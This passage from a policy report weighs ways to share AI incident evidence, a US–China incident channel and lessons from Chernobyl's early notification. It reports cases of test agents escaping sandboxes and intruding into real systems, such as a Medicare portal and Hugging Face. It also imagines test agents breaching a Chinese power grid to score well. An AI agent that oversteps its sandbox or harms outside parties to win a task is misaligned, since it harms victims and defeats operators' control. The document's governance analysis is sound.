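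Companies also worry about liability, because a report filed promptly might contain the admission a victim needs to win a lawsuit. The National Law Review notes that the US practices do not address legal privilege, and advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. Privilege can protect communications with lawyers from a court's demand for documents, but usually not the underlying facts or ordinary logs. A foreign victim might therefore get the transcripts but not the company's analysis of what went wrong.

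Logs may also be gone by the time anyone asks for them. Parnes warns that organisations often keep audit logs for only 90 days, a period that would have ended on 17 September in the Medicare case. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs must record an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or the tasks it gives to other agents.

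Public databases avoid some of the secrecy because they rely mainly on news reports and submissions from readers. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. The increase may reflect more incidents, more journalists covering AI or both. The database accepts "alleged" harm, which makes sense for a public archive but means an entry does not establish what caused the harm. The OECD's monitor also searches the news for incidents. Press reports often describe a victim's loss and a company's response, but rarely include server logs or show which model took which action.

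As a result, the databases are more useful for finding similar cases than for attributing a particular one. They also miss incidents that nobody has publicised. The Medicare intrusion could not have appeared in a database of news reports until September. Parnes's count suggests that AI developers have had more than 80 incidents of unauthorised action during training or testing. They disclosed about 30 between July and October.

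### Three ways to share more

Governments could encourage companies to report incidents by promising not to punish them. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database on this basis, and a committee advising the country's financial regulator recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach". In the United States, pilots who promptly report an accidental safety violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, so aviation authorities learn about near misses they would otherwise never hear of. The same approach could bring in reports of AI intrusions that victims have not noticed, which companies could otherwise keep quiet about with little chance of being caught.

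NASA's reporting system removes names from the reports, but doing the same for AI incidents would defeat the purpose of tracing them. Services Australia needed to know whose agent had entered the portal and whom to ask for the transcript. A reporting system for AI incidents could protect companies from fines while still giving victims the operator's name, although companies could then be sued. Immunity could also reward a company that had ignored earlier warnings. Australia's planned law would combine mandatory reporting with limited protection for companies that report promptly.

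A threat-sharing centre would speed up the exchange of technical evidence. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes such continuous exchanges between companies, researchers and governments from formal reports to an authority. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a centre, and leading developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If Hugging Face had been able to share the hostname it found, OpenAI might have recognised its own system before 20 July. A centre could also have warned every developer using Irregular's environment as soon as Anthropic found the open connection.

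Such a centre mostly helps its members. A health agency in Australia or a volunteer who maintains free software would probably not belong to it, and competing developers may hold back anything embarrassing. Members might also insist that regulators cannot use what they share. NIST is working on related problems, including what responders should log and how they should share technical evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Common log formats would make it easier to match a victim's records with a developer's, with or without a centre.

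National AI institutes could pass evidence between governments through their existing network. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US formed it in 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together, and their staff can understand an agent's transcript. If OpenAI had told NIST about the Medicare intrusion in mid-August, NIST could have called its Australian counterpart and reached the right officials almost a month before the email to a public inbox.

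However, the members created the network to improve testing, not to handle emergencies, and nothing obliges them to pass on an incident report. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the places they examined can act on what they find in their evaluations. The institutes can also have conflicts of interest, as the UK's did when agents in its own tests attacked real people and organisations. China is not a member, so evidence about a Chinese model or a Chinese victim would have to go through another channel.

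## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed to create their own channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They had already agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The last official talks before that were in May 2024, as Xiao pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

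### What the two governments have said

The United States and China established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House announced both in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet about the visit, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same commitments the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but called the technology AI. The ministry later said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference would matter only if one side argued that an incident with an ordinary model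 fell outside the channel.

The Chinese statement also promises a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes that statement as giving few details. Neither government has explained which communication line officials would use if an AI agent entered a military network.

In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which either government could quickly notify the other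 of a serious incident involving its own models. Bessent had earlier named uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Donald Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, but Global Times's report of the meeting does not mention the incident channel. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day, in Washington, he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)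 found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In late November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The leaders' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng expects both to attend (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

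### What remains undefined

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent referred to each side's own models, but it is unclear whether China would have to send an alert if somebody in Brazil attacked a US hospital with a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen, or how it would learn of the attack. Governments also need a way to ask whose agent was responsible for an intrusion at one of their hospitals or power companies, because they may not know which country to blame.

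It is also unclear who would answer. In the earlier talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while several Chinese ministries and agencies took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A diplomat could answer quickly but know nothing about the incident. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that many of China's most experienced technical specialists work at private institutes, which cannot demand a company's internal records. Officials may also decline to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to call him after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

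Bessent spoke of prompt warnings, but the governments have not announced a deadline or said what evidence an alert should contain. To set a deadline, they would have to decide whether it runs from when a company discovers an incident or from when its government does. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That might be enough for a general warning about a new kind of failure, but a government trying to trace an intrusion would need addresses, times and commands.

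### If American agents entered a Chinese power company

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warns that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the US or China, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests how such an incident might happen.

Suppose a US developer is testing several hundred agents on hacking tasks, and the agents find a way onto the internet. They break into the office network of an electricity company in Guangdong, looking for anything that might help them score well. By morning they have copied passwords for the system that controls the company's substations.

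Chinese investigators would see connections from a rented machine in Singapore and from the leaked accounts of ordinary Chinese users. The intruders have stolen passwords and mapped the network but have not asked for money, which is much how a military preparing for sabotage would behave. Beijing would recognise the pattern, because the US government has accused a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, of hiding in American infrastructure for that purpose. The investigators might also find the name of one of the developer's internal servers, but they could take it for a planted clue or a sign that the company was working for American intelligence.

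Washington might know nothing at this point. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to learn that its own agents were responsible. If Beijing called first, American officials could ask the military and the intelligence agencies whether the operation was theirs. If the answer was a truthful "no", officials would still have to ask several companies to search their records to find out whose it was. The search would go much faster if Beijing supplied the Singapore address, the connection times and the server name. Beijing might hesitate, because it would be showing a rival how someone had broken into its power grid and how much its investigators had noticed.

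Once the developer had found the run, Washington could send more than an apology.

| What the message could contain | How Beijing could check it | Why Beijing might still suspect an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's name, the machines and the times | Compare them with the power company's logs | A deliberate attacker would know them too |
| The exact minute when the agents will stop | Watch the traffic | An attacker with the passwords could afford to stop |
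| A list of what the agents took, changed and left behind | Look for items its investigators had missed | The list might omit one hidden way back in |
| The agents' instructions and transcripts | Match the commands with the server's records | Someone could have rewritten the instructions |
| Other victims of the same run, including American ones | Ask those victims | The other intrusions could be a cover |
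| A test plan whose hash an outside body received before the test | Recalculate the hash | The plan might be genuine but incomplete |

The first three items mainly show that the sender knows or controls what the agents did. They are weak evidence of whether anyone wanted the agents to do it. Evidence can change Beijing's mind about intent only if an innocent government is much more likely to have it than a guilty one.

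Suppose Beijing initially thinks an attack is three times as likely as an accident. If an innocent government would always apologize and a guilty one would send the same apology half the time, an apology would lower the odds of an attack only from 3:1 to 1.5:1. If a guilty government could produce a convincing test plan, deposited in advance, only one time in 30, the plan would lower the odds from 3:1 to 1:10. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should deposit its records before anything goes wrong.

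Beijing would find the evidence harder to believe because of who sent it. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in 2025, and a former head of the NSA joined its board in 2024. The voluntary US practices on control incidents call for developers to send details to the NSA, which also spies on China, so Beijing would have reason to doubt a transcript that came through the agency. It might trust a copy from the developer or an outside evaluator a little more, particularly if the commands in it matched records that only the Chinese victim had.

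The leaders' reported understanding about military decisions would help only a little. Washington could point out that it had promised not to let AI take major military actions on its own, but the promise is unwritten, and stealing passwords might not count as a major action.

### Speed and escalation

The best argument for the channel is that governments can use it before they know what happened. Beijing could ask about the intrusion while its engineers were disconnecting the substations, and Washington could reply within an hour that it had not ordered one and was checking with developers. That reply might delay retaliation by a day. Without a known contact, officials could spend that day passing the question between embassies and ministries. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, even though the United States and Australia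 are allies.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint, thinks both governments want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. In the same article, Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, expects limited results but considers shared observations and joint monitoring of incidents an important start. By exchanging a few minor alerts, officials would also learn what a normal one looks like and which experts to call.

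One weakness of the channel is that it connects governments, while companies hold the evidence. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord on AI safety that six technology companies signed in September does not require them to notify regulators either. The US government also has limited capacity to check a company's explanation, since the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AISI.

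A large developer whose name is already known probably wouldn't refuse a call from the White House while China was threatening to retaliate. But this doesn't help if Washington doesn't know whom to call, or if the developer has deleted its logs. China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin argue that its regulators need better access to technical expertise and computing power to use the channel well.

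Another worry is that the other side could use an admission against the country that made it. China could publish an American alert as proof that US companies are reckless, and the United States could do the same to China. An alert could also have legal consequences. If China told the United States that a machine on American soil was attacking China's grid, the United States could no longer claim ignorance, just as Albania could not in the Corfu Channel case. If the United States then failed to act, China would have the beginnings of a legal case.

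The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that sending an alert is not an admission of responsibility and that neither side will publish one without the other's consent. They would also have to consider that a government that hid an intrusion would look guilty if the other side found out. This is a weaker reason to disclose an intrusion when the victim has noticed nothing, as in the Medicare case, because the other side might never find out.

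A government could also lie. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy in person that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, when Kennedy already had photographs of the missile sites. An attacker could use the AI channel to blame an intrusion on a runaway test and gain a few more hours inside a network. The sensible response is to keep disconnecting machines and changing passwords while the two sides talk. Beijing would lose little by listening to a false assurance as long as it did not relax its defences.

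### What Sweden could learn from fallout

At 1:23 am on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government had still made no public announcement at about 7 am on 28 April, when a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 km away, set off a radiation alarm with his shoes. Managers suspected a leak and evacuated most of the staff. But there was contamination outside the buildings as well, and other sites in Sweden and Finland were measuring it too.

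Swedish scientists then used the isotopes in the fallout to work out what kind of accident it was. The samples contained caesium-134, which builds up over months in a working reactor, whereas a nuclear bomb makes almost none. They also contained plenty of iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, so the release had to be recent. Meteorologists used wind records to trace the air back south-east into the Soviet Union.

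Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and officials there said they knew of no accident. Soviet television broadcast a short announcement about Chernobyl at 9 pm Moscow time, almost 68 hours after the explosion and about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark.

Five months later, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China are both parties. The convention addresses each matter that their AI channel leaves open. A state must give notice when an accident has caused, or may cause, a radioactive release across a border that could affect another country's radiological safety. It must do so "forthwith", directly or through the agency, and must name a contact who is available at all times. It must also report the time, place and nature of the accident, its cause if known, what was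 released, and weather and monitoring data.

Even these rules are loose. The convention requires notice "forthwith" but gives no deadline in hours, sets no radiation level for the threshold, and has no penalty for failing to report. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably have a similar exception for military systems, which would let a government avoid reporting an incident by calling the system military.

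The convention is easier to rely on than an AI equivalent would be, because other countries can detect fallout themselves. An AI agent's traffic can be relayed through another country to hide where it came from, which is impossible with a radioactive cloud. Faking the isotopes would require the contents of a reactor, whereas anyone can plant a false clue to an agent's origin by typing another company's server name into a command. Sweden also had few possible sources to consider, since the world had only a few hundred power reactors, nearly all at known sites, while agents can run on any of millions of rented computers.

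Finding the reactor also answered most of the later questions about origin, because a nuclear power station doesn't move, its operator works on site, and the Soviet state owned this one. Finding the machine behind an AI intrusion settles much less. Intent was also much clearer in 1986. Sweden did not have to consider whether the Soviet Union had caused the accident deliberately to attack it, but whether the incident was a deliberate attack would be the main question in the Guangdong case.

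A government can deny responsibility even when there is physical evidence against it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that nuclear plants produce. French and German scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were the source. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply. Still, scientists could compare measurements from dozens of stations in different countries without Russia's help. If Washington denied the intrusion in Guangdong, Beijing might have only its own logs to show other governments, unless the hosting company in Singapore had kept records and was willing to release them.
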